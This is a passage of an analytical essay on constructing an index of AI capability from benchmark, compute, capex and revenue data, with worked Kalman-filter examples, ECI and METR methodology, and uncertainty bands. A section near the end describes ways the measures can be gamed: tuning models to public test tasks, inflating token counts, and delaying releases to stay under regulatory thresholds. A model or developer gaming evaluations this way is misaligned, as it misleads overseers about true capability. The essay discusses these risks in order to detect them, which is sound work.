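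Given those values, the standard way to estimate C is the Kalman filter, which alternates between forecasting and correcting. In this invented example, the previous estimate was 9 with a variance of 3, the drift is 1, and shocks have a variance of 1. The forecast for the new period is therefore 10, with a variance of 4 because uncertainty about the shock adds to uncertainty about the starting point.

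Then a spending figure comes in. Taken alone, it would put capability at 14, with an error variance of 12. The filter moves the estimate only part of the way from 10 to 14:

share of the way = forecast variance ÷ (forecast variance + error variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.25

new estimate = 10 + 0.25 × (14 − 10) = 11

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3

The next benchmark reading is 12, with an error variance of 1. The share is now 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the estimate moves from 11 to 11.75 and the variance falls to 0.75.

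The spending figure was 4 units away from the forecast and moved it by 1. The benchmark reading was 1 unit away from the updated estimate and moved it by 0.75. In the final result, the forecast has a weight of 19%, spending 6% and the benchmark 75%, each proportional to one divided by its variance. Spending has little weight because its error variance of 12 means a typical error of about 3.5, so a reading 4 units too high would not be unusual.

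A series that responds weakly to capability also gets little weight, even if its publisher measures it well. Suppose a series has a loading of 0.5, a reading of 7 and an error variance of 3. It implies a capability of 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14, but dividing by the loading also raises the error variance to 3 ÷ 0.5² = 12. The filter would give this estimate the same weight as the spending figure.

The calculation assumes that the errors of different series are unrelated. Suppose a chip series also read 14 with an error variance of 12, and arrived after the spending figure but before the benchmark. The final estimate would then be 11.6 instead of 11, and its variance 2.4 instead of 3. But if the chip series recorded the same purchases as the spending series, it would add no information, and the estimate should have stayed at 11. The builder can merge such series beforehand or allow for correlated errors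 in the model.

### Late, missing and badly timed data

To combine weekly and quarterly data, the builder runs the model in weeks. A weekly series gives the filter a reading every week. Quarterly capex gives it one reading every 13 weeks, which the model relates to the average of C over those weeks. (The match is only approximate for a series in logs, because the log of a quarterly total isn't the average of the weekly logs.)

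When a series has no value for a week, the filter skips the correction from that series and uses the others. If no series has a value, the estimate is just the forecast. In the example, two more periods without data would take the estimate from 11.75 to 13.75 and the variance from 0.75 to 2.75. The builder doesn't have to invent a value for the gap, and the larger variance shows the reader that the estimate has become less certain. The same approach can handle a survey that changes its question, as the Census Bureau's did in November 2025. The builder can treat the old and new versions as two series, each with gaps, although this adds another loading to estimate.

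Some series follow capability with a delay. Artemova and colleagues let a series depend on past as well as present values of the hidden variable:

xᵢₜ = λᵢ₀Cₜ + λᵢ₁Cₜ₋₁ + λᵢ₂Cₜ₋₂ + … + eᵢₜ

If firms take about two quarters to adopt a new model, the adoption series will depend mostly on Cₜ₋₂. A new adoption figure then mainly corrects the estimate for two quarters ago, which in turn changes the current estimate.

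Capex has the opposite problem because it comes before the capability it pays for. If a data centre takes a year to build, the indicator's builder can use spending from the third quarter of 2026 as a reading of capability in the third quarter of 2027.

Extreme readings can also badly distort the estimate. If the spending figure in the example had been 50 instead of 14, the filter would still have moved its estimate a quarter of the way towards it, from 10 to 20. The difference of 40 is ten times the typical difference under the model (the two variances add up to 16, whose square root is 4), so a mistake or a one-off event is a much better explanation than a sudden doubling of capability.

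Economic indices had this problem during the pandemic. Artemova and colleagues report that the Philadelphia Fed treated all of 2020 as missing data in its coincident indices for US states and stopped publishing the corresponding leading indices. The New York Fed suspended its running estimate of GDP for two years. Artemova and colleagues propose an alternative that includes error distributions in which extreme values are less rare, so an extreme reading moves the estimate much less. They used it to rebuild the Conference Board's leading index for the US economy, which had been falling since December 2021 while the corresponding coincident index rose. The rebuilt index fell in 2022 but began rising again after June 2023.

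That is a more plausible history, but agreement with the coincident index doesn't show that the rebuilt version forecasts better. For AI, such a model would be somewhat less distorted by a one-off contract or a sudden collapse in token prices. It would also register a real jump in capability more slowly, because the jump would look like an outlier until more data confirmed it.

### What the hidden variable refers to

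The data can't determine the unit of C, because doubling every value of C and halving every loading leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Artemova and colleagues fix the unit by convention, setting the average of squared loading ÷ error variance across the series to 1. Setting one loading to 1 also works.

However, choosing a unit doesn't establish what the hidden variable represents. The model estimates whatever the series have in common, and its builder decides what to call it. When investors become more enthusiastic about AI, share prices rise, developers raise more money, and companies order chips and start building data centres. A model that uses only these series could easily produce a good measure of enthusiasm labelled "AI capability", and the statistical fit wouldn't reveal the mistake.

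The most direct remedy is to add the ECI as another series with a loading of 1, so that C is in ECI points. But this only fixes the unit. If the ECI's error variance is estimated with the rest of the model, the best fit may be one in which C follows the market series and the ECI is a noisy reading of it. The builder should therefore set the variance from outside the model, and the value chosen determines how closely the index follows the test scores. In the data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which implies an error variance of about 3. In another edition from Epoch AI, the score is 0.4 points lower but the interval is twice as wide, which would make the variance about four times as large.

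Anchoring has a price. The ECI can't then serve as an independent check, and C inherits whatever the benchmarks get wrong.

A builder who wants to keep the ECI as a check can instead fix the loadings from outside evidence. The AI Futures Project found that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the loading for the base-10 logarithm of revenue would be 1/15. Enthusiasm can still push revenue up, but it can't change the loading. However, outside estimates are scarce and go out of date. This one also comes from ECI scores, so the ECI would be a less independent check than it seems.

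Compute needs different treatment because it is a cause of capability. With Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5, fivefold growth in training compute implies a gain of 10.5 points a year. If measured capability rises by 14, reading it off compute alone gives an answer that falls another 3.5 points behind each year. The gap comes from better algorithms, and it keeps growing, so the model can't treat it as random error. It is better to put training compute, K, into the equation for progress:

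Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + d + 6.5 × (ln Kₜ − ln Kₜ₋₁) + uₜ

The drift then covers algorithms and everything else except compute. It would be 3.5 points a year if training compute grew fivefold, or 8 points a year if it grew 2.5-fold.

A more ambitious remedy is to give the model two hidden variables, capability and the investment cycle:

xᵢₜ = λᵢCₜ + μᵢIₜ + eᵢₜ

where Iₜ is the state of the cycle and μᵢ is how strongly series i responds to it. Suppose benchmarks put capability at 12, and capex, which responds equally to capability and the cycle, reads 15. Leaving errors aside, the cycle must stand at 3. If capex rises to 18 in the next quarter while benchmarks stay at 12, the cycle has risen to 6 and capability has not changed. With only one hidden variable, some of that rise would have ended up in capability.

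The builder can separate the two variables only by adding restrictions. An obvious one is that test scores don't respond to the investment cycle, so their μ is zero. Another is that the cycle returns to normal over time, as in the business-cycle models, while capability keeps its gains. The New York Fed's economists have an easier task because manufacturers report their new orders, a fairly direct measure of demand, whereas no comparable survey measures enthusiasm for AI.

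This version fits the problem best, but with test scores and four market series, the builder has to estimate seven loadings, five error variances and four numbers that describe how the two hidden variables move. Four years of quarterly data aren't enough to estimate all of these when most of the series share a trend. For now, anchoring to the ECI with a fixed error variance seems the best of the three, and a builder could add the investment cycle once the data include at least one downturn.

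### The ECI as a working case

The ECI is the nearest thing to such a model already in use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates a model's score on a benchmark to three hidden quantities:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A steep slope means scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability, because the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

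On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, their expected scores would be 23%, 57% and 88%. A benchmark with a difficulty of 5 would hardly separate them, since all three would score close to zero.

The link to the factor model becomes clear if we take the log-odds of the score:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = αC − αD

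The slope α is a loading, and αD is a constant for each benchmark. Benchmarks take the place of the economic series, and AI models take the place of time periods. The ECI lacks an equation for how capability changes over time. It scores existing models and makes no forecast between releases, though Epoch AI fits trend lines to the scores afterwards.

The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared because other models link them. The researchers excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, and Epoch AI still applies this rule. They chose the values of C, D and α that made the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. To solve the same identification problem as in the factor model, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty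 of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results for the published index.

There is some evidence that the capability score is informative beyond the benchmarks. The researchers fitted a line relating the score to the log of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which they had both, and tested it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the log time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

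*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since changed the fitting method to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. Soon afterwards, Tim H (2026) pointed out a weakness of the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A likely reason for this sensitivity is that no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so the builder has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. A replacement of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that difference equals 0.77 units of capability, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Including other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but perfect scores are most common among the best models, so the problem is probably greatest at the frontier.

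Lee's Epoch AI analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives a frontier value of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Newer models have probably overtaken GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on a rival index in November 2026, and Globaia gives that model an ECI of 174. Some of its eight-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could come from the new fitting method.

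A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Astra has a record score of 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but it scores 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall ranking is therefore wrong for anyone who mainly wants a model for programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern in earlier models, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several doing worse on one that involves images.

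The ECI excludes cost and the number of people who use a model by design. It also excludes benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head comparison, because the equation works only with scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

A more serious omission may be work that is hard to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon and the ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. He also reports that from June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than forecast. His evidence covers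 only part of the frontier, because he uses little if any data from Anthropic, where METR found the fastest recent progress. But it is a good reason to call C "capability on gradable tasks".

### What market data add

The ECI already measures capability, but one reason to add data on chips, capex and revenue is that they help when there is no recent test score, which is when they are most useful. The filter example shows this if the order of the data is reversed. Had the benchmark reading of 12 come before the spending figure, it would have moved the estimate from 10 to 11.6 and cut the variance from 4 to 0.8. The spending figure would then have moved the estimate to 11.75 and cut the variance to 0.75, the same final result as before. Spending removed a quarter of the variance when it came first, but only about 6% when it came after the benchmark.

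Epoch AI's data show such a gap. The best score changed hands 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, but no model set a new record from 17 December 2024 to 31 March 2025. Chip rental prices come out daily and capex quarterly, whether or not anyone releases a model.

However, the drift alone can be a strong alternative to market data in these gaps. Epoch AI's trend line, which uses no market data and was fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, reaches 165.3 in early September, when OpenAI released Astra, which scored 166. The line did much worse in November, when it was about six points below Globaia's figure for Fable 5.2. An index builder would want market data to reveal that kind of jump, but growth in chip sales had not sped up beforehand.

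Market data also cover work that the public hasn't seen. Companies buy and run chips for a model months before they release it, and some models never become widely available. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's ECI code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The resulting scores could cover unreleased models, but too few results link the internal and public data for outsiders to compare the two scales.

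A builder has to decide whether C refers to the best released model or the best model that exists. If C includes unreleased models, the ECI is a delayed measure of it. With three months between the end of training and release, and progress of 14 points a year, the public score would be about 3.5 points too low. Spending data could help estimate the difference, but they show only that a developer is working on something and give little idea of how good it is.

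Unlike test scores, capex plans and share prices also reflect expectations, so they should be more informative about the drift than about present capability. In the model, such a series would depend on dₜ instead of Cₜ. Optimism would then not raise the estimate of what AI can do today, though it could still make the forecast too high.

If a developer tunes a model to do well on popular tests, the ECI may overstate the model's capability, and investors may put more money into the developer because of the same scores. The test result and the investment would then share an error. A filter that treats their errors as independent would overestimate progress by more, and report a smaller variance, than one that accounts for the shared error.

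## Uncertainty bands and how to test them

A 90% uncertainty band around an index should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Its actual coverage depends on which errors the builder has allowed for, and a statistical model's standard band allows for only some of them.

| Source of error | Example | Does a factor model's usual band cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An analyst overestimates chip sales | Yes, if the builder has the size of the errors and the links between them right |
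| Estimated parameters | The slope of capability on compute is 4, not 6.5 | Only with an extra step |
| Choice of series and weights | The builder picks one price study over another | No |
| Later revisions | A publisher corrects its figures | No |
| Wrong model | The series share an investment cycle as well as capability | No |

The variance from a Kalman filter covers measurement error and shocks to capability, but it is calculated as if the loadings and drift were known. Errors in these parameters can build up over time, while random measurement errors partly cancel out. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the builder uses a slope of 6.5 when the true slope is 4, compute alone adds 4 ECI points too many each year, or 12 after three years without test scores to correct the estimate.

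### Errors that move together

Averaging several series reduces error only if their errors differ. For n series that each have a standard error of s, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other,

standard error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

With four series and independent errors, the standard error is 0.5s. With a correlation of 0.6 it is 0.84s, so the four series give about as much precision as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more series of the same kind hardly helps, because the standard error can't fall below 0.77s (s times the square root of 0.6) however many there are.

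If s is 10 index points and the builder assumes independence, the published 90% band is ±8.2 points. But if the correlation is really 0.6, that band contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

Capex, chip sales and data-centre power share errors because they record the same purchases. When Microsoft buys Nvidia servers, the purchase counts towards both Microsoft's capex and the chip estimates, and Epoch AI derives its power totals from those chip estimates. A survey of firms that use AI probably doesn't share these errors. If each of the four series has an error with standard deviation s, the errors in the three compute series correlate at 0.6, and the survey's error is independent, a plain average of all four has a standard error of 0.69s. Averaging the compute series first, and then averaging the result with the survey, reduces this to 0.66s.

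Errors that persist over time distort growth rates less than levels. An analyst who overestimates the number of chips by a fifth every quarter still gets the growth rate right. If two readings of a series each have a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the change between them has a standard error of 0.45s, compared with 1.41s if the errors were independent. An index therefore needs separate bands for its level and its change.

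Comparisons between AI models raise the same issue. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet is obviously more capable. The intervals are wide, but overlap is a poor test of whether one model is better, because METR calculates each model's interval separately even though the models attempt the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI, both time horizons are too long, and much of that shared error cancels out in a comparison. Using the same resampled tasks for both models would show more clearly whether one is better.

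### Bootstrap bands

A bootstrap repeats a calculation on many artificial datasets and records how much the answer varies. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this method for the time horizon. METR has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. It draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and the same item can be drawn more than once. It then estimates the horizon again from each draw. If the result depends heavily on a few tasks, the estimate changes a lot in draws that leave them out. For recent models, the resulting interval often runs from half the estimate to double it.

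Epoch AI puts a band around its ECI trend line using 500 bootstrap versions of the index. It refits the line in each version and adds the typical scatter of models around the line. For 3 September 2026, the line gives 165.3 and the 90% band runs from 162.0 to 170.8. The band is for the score of the next record-setting model, so it is wider than a band for the trend line alone.

Shuffling the quarters of an economic series would destroy the order that makes it a trend, so the builder has to simulate whole histories instead. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does this in its Transformation Tracker, which looks for signs that AI is transforming the US economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) sets out the method for its 12 indicators:

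1. Transform each indicator so that a rise points towards transformation, with log-odds for shares.
2. Fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, which typically start in 1997, and estimate how long deviations from the line tend to last.
3. Use the result to generate an artificial history, and fit the same model to that history. Repeating this many times accounts for uncertainty about the estimated trend.
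4. Simulate values after 2019 from each refitted model, with the trend held flat from 2010.
5. Compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated ones. At or above the 95th percentile it counts as strong evidence, and from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. At or below the 20th it counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. The mild ones included real interest rates and electricity generation, while growth in output and productivity was neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven with no evidence for May, so the net change was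 one more mild grade.

The lab grades each indicator separately and doesn't combine them into an index. A count of the grades would be hard to interpret because the indicators are correlated. If nothing had changed in the economy and the 12 indicators were independent, the chance of six or more reaching the 80th percentile would be about 2%. With a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, it would be about 17%. The true correlations are unknown, but some of the indicators overlap, since software enters two of them and output growth is part of labour productivity growth.

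The decision to hold the trend flat from 2010 also affects the grades. Suppose the log-odds of a share have risen by 0.02 a year since 1997, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. By 2026 the log-odds are 0.32 above their 2010 level, far beyond the 95th percentile of about 0.16, so the rise counts as strong evidence even though it only continues the old trend. The lab chose a flat trend because it regards the persistence of such rises as evidence. This choice is defensible for a theory in which capital's share keeps rising, but a strong grade does not show that AI caused the rise.

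An index of AI progress could use the same method for electricity or computer investment, which have long data records, but not easily for AI chips or tokens, because there are no comparable data from two decades before the current boom.

### A band for design choices

A bootstrap leaves the design of the index unchanged, so it doesn't show how much the design matters. To test that, the builder can list every defensible choice of series, transformation and weights, then recalculate the index for each combination. The table shows the results for the yearly growth of the four-series index built earlier from public figures. Chip capacity grows by a factor of either 3.3 or 2.5 a year, and efficiency comes from either Epoch AI's price estimate or Zhu's. The weights are equal across either the four series or three groups, with chips and capex sharing one group.

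| Efficiency | Chip growth | Equal weights by series | Equal weights by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 13 times | 3.3 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| Epoch AI, 13 times | 2.5 times | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Zhu, 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Zhu, 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |

The eight versions give growth of 1.7 to 3.6 times a year. Most of that range comes from the choice of efficiency estimate. Grouping the series raises growth with Epoch AI's estimate but lowers it with Zhu's, so the builder should vary the choices together rather than one at a time.

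This range is not a 90% band, because the eight versions are not a random sample of possible indices. Adding five more versions based on Zhu's data would make low growth look more common without making it more likely. The builder should fix the list before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to drop a version with an unwelcome result. Some versions, such as those that use z-scores, can't be compared as growth rates. The builder can instead check whether they support the same conclusion, for example that progress was faster in 2026 than in 2025.

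It seems best to publish the design range and the statistical band separately, because more data could narrow the statistical band, but the design range will narrow only if people agree on what the index should contain.

METR carried out a similar exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon is about 12 hours. METR assumes that

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of a task, h is the model's horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which this formula treats as almost impossible. To accommodate the failures, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which can lengthen the estimated horizon.

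METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model that does better on some tasks and no worse on the others should not get a lower score, so the formula is probably wrong in some way. A bootstrap would not reveal this, because it fits the same formula to every draw.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Correcting for such errors in task length might shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% under the current type of curve, though METR is very unsure of this figure.

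METR finds that reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates within its published intervals. But most of them give recent models lower 50% horizons, so the intervals are probably centred too high even if they are wide enough.

### Corrections and new versions

In March 2026, METR revised its published results after removing a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so the estimated rate of progress also fell. According to METR (2026), horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, which means they doubled roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, a 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress.

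Revisions can also come from better data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has changed its Intelligence Index more often. The index is a weighted average of test results, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability currently each have a quarter of the weight (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In August 2026, the company released version 4.1.1, in which scores rose slightly because grading had become more robust (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5 led with 63. In September, the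 company added two tests and dropped one on which the best models had reached the ceiling. It had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable during major model launches.

Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 27 October, adding two more tests, replacing or revising three and removing three. The new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A chart that joined the versions would show the best available AI getting worse between August and October, although the main change was that the tests had become harder. In November, PYMNTS reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably on version 5. If so, the 65 can be compared with the 58 but not with the earlier 63.

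The new tests in version 5 changed the distances between models, widening the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model from 3 points to 12. Adding five points to every new score therefore can't make the new scores comparable with the old ones. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately and leaves the new score blank for models without one. This is less convenient than a single series, but it avoids creating a false trend.

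Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an "item response theory" estimate, the same family of methods as the ECI. These methods can put old and new tests on one scale if enough models have been tested on both. With a separate index measuring progress, the index that helps customers choose a model can change as their work changes.

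A composite indicator will inherit revisions from all its series. Its builder should save every vintage (the data as they stood on a given date) and measure how far the first published values later move. If the model's standard error is 4 points and past revisions had a typical size of 3, the combined standard error is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 points

provided the two kinds of error are unrelated. A new index has no record of revisions, so its first bands will probably be too narrow.

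### Three tests

An indicator of capability should forecast later ECI values better than the ECI's own trend does. Otherwise, a reader could ignore the compute, investment and deployment data and extend the ECI trend in a straight line. To test this, the builder would use the indicator and the trend at the end of each quarter to make separate forecasts of the best ECI score six months ahead, then compare both with the actual score.

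The forecast must use only data that were available on its date. A forecast dated 31 December can't use capex for October to December, which companies publish about four weeks later. It also can't use weights or delays that the builder chose after seeing how the following year turned out. The target must also come from a fixed version of the ECI, since a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index could make a good forecast look bad.

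The trend is a strong baseline. A straight line through the nine record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025 rises about 13 points a year. It misses the four records set in the first half of 2026 by 0.0, 1.3, 2.7 and 1.8 points. This test slightly favours the line, because the scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data rather than the version a forecaster would have had in December. But there is little room to improve on such small misses when the scores themselves are uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last of the four models, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a perfect forecast of its capability could still miss its published score by two points.

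A second test is coverage, meaning whether 90% bands contain the result about 90% of the time. Nobody observes true capability, so the builder has to test bands for something observable, such as the next record ECI score, and those bands must include the ECI's own measurement error. The builder can also simulate data in which true capability is known and count how often the band contains it. The simulation should include errors shared across series, because good coverage with independent errors is weak evidence of good coverage for real series that share errors.

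The third test is a boom in spending without any gain in capability. The recent data contain no clear example, so this test also has to use a simulation. In the invented filter from the previous section, capability normally rises by 1 unit each period, benchmark readings have an error variance of 1, and spending readings have an error variance of 12. If capability stops rising, benchmark readings reflect this correctly, and spending readings stay 10 units too high, the estimate settles about 1.4 units above the true value. The 90% band is ±1.3, so the true value falls just outside it and the filter narrowly fails the test.

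Suppose the builder adds two more series that record the same spending and treats their errors as independent. The error then grows, with the estimate settling 2.5 units too high, while the band narrows slightly to ±1.2. An indicator passes this test if it stays roughly flat during the simulated boom, or if its band widens enough to include zero progress.

### What 15 quarters can establish

There are 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. If the builder uses the first eight to estimate the model, seven remain for testing forecasts. An indicator no better than the trend would beat it in at least six of the seven quarters about 6% of the time, so only beating it in all seven would be convincing, and even that assumes the comparisons are independent. An indicator that really was better, and beat the trend in 65% of quarters in the long run, would beat it in all seven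 only about 5% of the time. The test would therefore very likely fail to show that a useful indicator is better than the trend.

Coverage would also be hard to establish even if all 15 quarters were available for testing. A correct 90% band would miss four or more times in about 6% of cases, so a builder might reject any band that misses at least four times. But the band from the earlier example, which has a true coverage of only 67%, would pass this test about 23% of the time. Forecast errors in neighbouring quarters also tend to be related, so 15 quarters provide less information than 15 independent trials.

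The time horizon has a similar problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* states its conclusion in its title. One commenter on it warned that the public data, with one data point per task, contain too little information, and that results based on them would be "very prior-driven", meaning they would depend mostly on assumptions made before seeing the data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that METR's data show a trend over several years but argues that they are too noisy for shorter periods. An index user therefore can't determine from such data whether progress sped up last quarter.

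Turning points matter most because they are where an indicator could do better than a straight line. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is one, and the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 may be another. A builder who adjusts the model until it would have caught both has no third case to test it on. Weekly data would not solve this, because 190 weekly values from the same period contain the same one or two turning points.

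The best remedy is to publish forecasts with their uncertainty bands in advance and keep the method unchanged for several years. Until then, the builder can rule out an indicator that performs very badly but can't show that a plausible one works.

### When the index becomes a target

PYMNTS notes that Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis index, so developers have a reason to care about their scores on it. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's measure was easy to influence in 2025. The best models then had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's data had only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics. Two more successes out of 14 raise the success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. A developer that trained its model on similar topics could get such a gain without intending to game the measure.

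It is hard to tell gaming from a real improvement. Opus 4.6's time horizon is 40% shorter without the public tasks, which could be a sign of gaming. Most of the difference comes from a few public tasks in AI research, including one on which the previous model never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. METR suspects that the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

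Artificial Analysis has responded to the risk of gaming by keeping more material private. Tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 20% of its index before September 2026, 40% from September and 60% in version 5. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions.

Compute and deployment data can be gamed in different ways. A company could raise its token volume by giving tokens away or by making its models write longer answers. If a government tied safety rules to the index, developers might delay a release that would push the index over a threshold, so as to look less advanced. Outsiders need the index's weights to check the calculation, but companies can also use them to find the series that would move the index with the least effort. To check for gaming, a builder can keep some related series out of the index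 and compare them with the series in it. For example, if token volume doubles while revenue and the number of users stay flat, the extra tokens probably don't reflect better AI.

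## How an index value differs from a prediction-market probability

An index value estimates a quantity at one moment, such as the capability of the best AI models, on a scale that the index's builder chose. A prediction-market probability is the price of a contract that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a defined event happens by a stated date. Traders and journalists read a price of 30 cents on a $1 contract as a 30% chance. A reader who sees an AI progress index at 62 out of 100 may mistake it for a 62% chance of something, most likely AGI.

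A prediction-market contract either pays or doesn't on its resolution date, so anyone can then score the forecast. A common score is the squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.49 (0.7²) if the event happens and 0.09 (0.3²) if it doesn't. An index value of 62 can't be scored this way because it has no resolution date.

The index value also depends on its scale. Suppose 0 stands for the best AI model of 2020 and 100 for a team of human experts. If the builder then sets 100 at a point 1.5 times as far from 0, an AI that scored 62 will score 41. The chance of AGI stays the same, because only the scale has changed.

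A probability also needs a deadline, which an index value lacks. If the index is now at 62 and rises by 10 points a year, and a score of 100 counts as the event, the event is very unlikely within one year and quite likely within six. The current index value is the same for both deadlines. A 90% band from 55 to 69 covers uncertainty about where AI stands now. It is good evidence that AI hasn't yet reached 100, but it doesn't give the probability that AI will get there by a given date.

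An index of a growing technology can normally be expected to keep rising, but a good probability should not move in a predictable direction, because forecasters who expect to raise their estimate next month have reason to raise it today. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) makes this point about AGI forecasts, though its author admits to feeling fairly sure which way the next update will go.

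### The Singularity Index

The Singularity Index, from the company Q16, can be mistaken for a probability because it runs from 0 to 1. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, defines the score as the share of the distance to superintelligence that AI has covered, with 1 as the threshold. Experts independently score the best AI systems in five areas: reasoning (which has the largest weight), capability trajectory, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and infrastructure and compute. Q16 combines these judgements with data on current systems and reports the median and the spread.

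A hypothetical index reading of 0.62 would not mean a 62% chance of superintelligence. It also wouldn't predict when superintelligence would arrive, because nobody has shown that each step of 0.1 is equally hard. If AI had taken ten years to reach 0.62, steady progress would cover the remaining 0.38 in about six more, but the last few steps could take much longer than the first.

Caruso concedes that the threshold has no precise definition and that the index is not a prediction tied to a date. He called the July 2026 reading preliminary because Q16 was still assembling its first round of expert scores. He also discloses that Q16 offers a paid version.

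Caruso's criticism of other people's AGI dates provides a good test for any index. He argues that a forecast needs a definition people can check, a date, and some consequence for the forecaster if it is wrong. He applies this test to Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank. In 2024, Son said superintelligence was about ten years away. By mid-2026, he said it was about two years away, while SoftBank was circulating a pitch deck built around it. The Singularity Index has no date or precise definition, so it isn't a forecast by this test, which is consistent with what Caruso claims for it.

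(Nasdaq publishes an unrelated share index with the same name. It stood at 3,010 in late July 2026, which nobody is likely to take for a probability.)

### When a price is a probability

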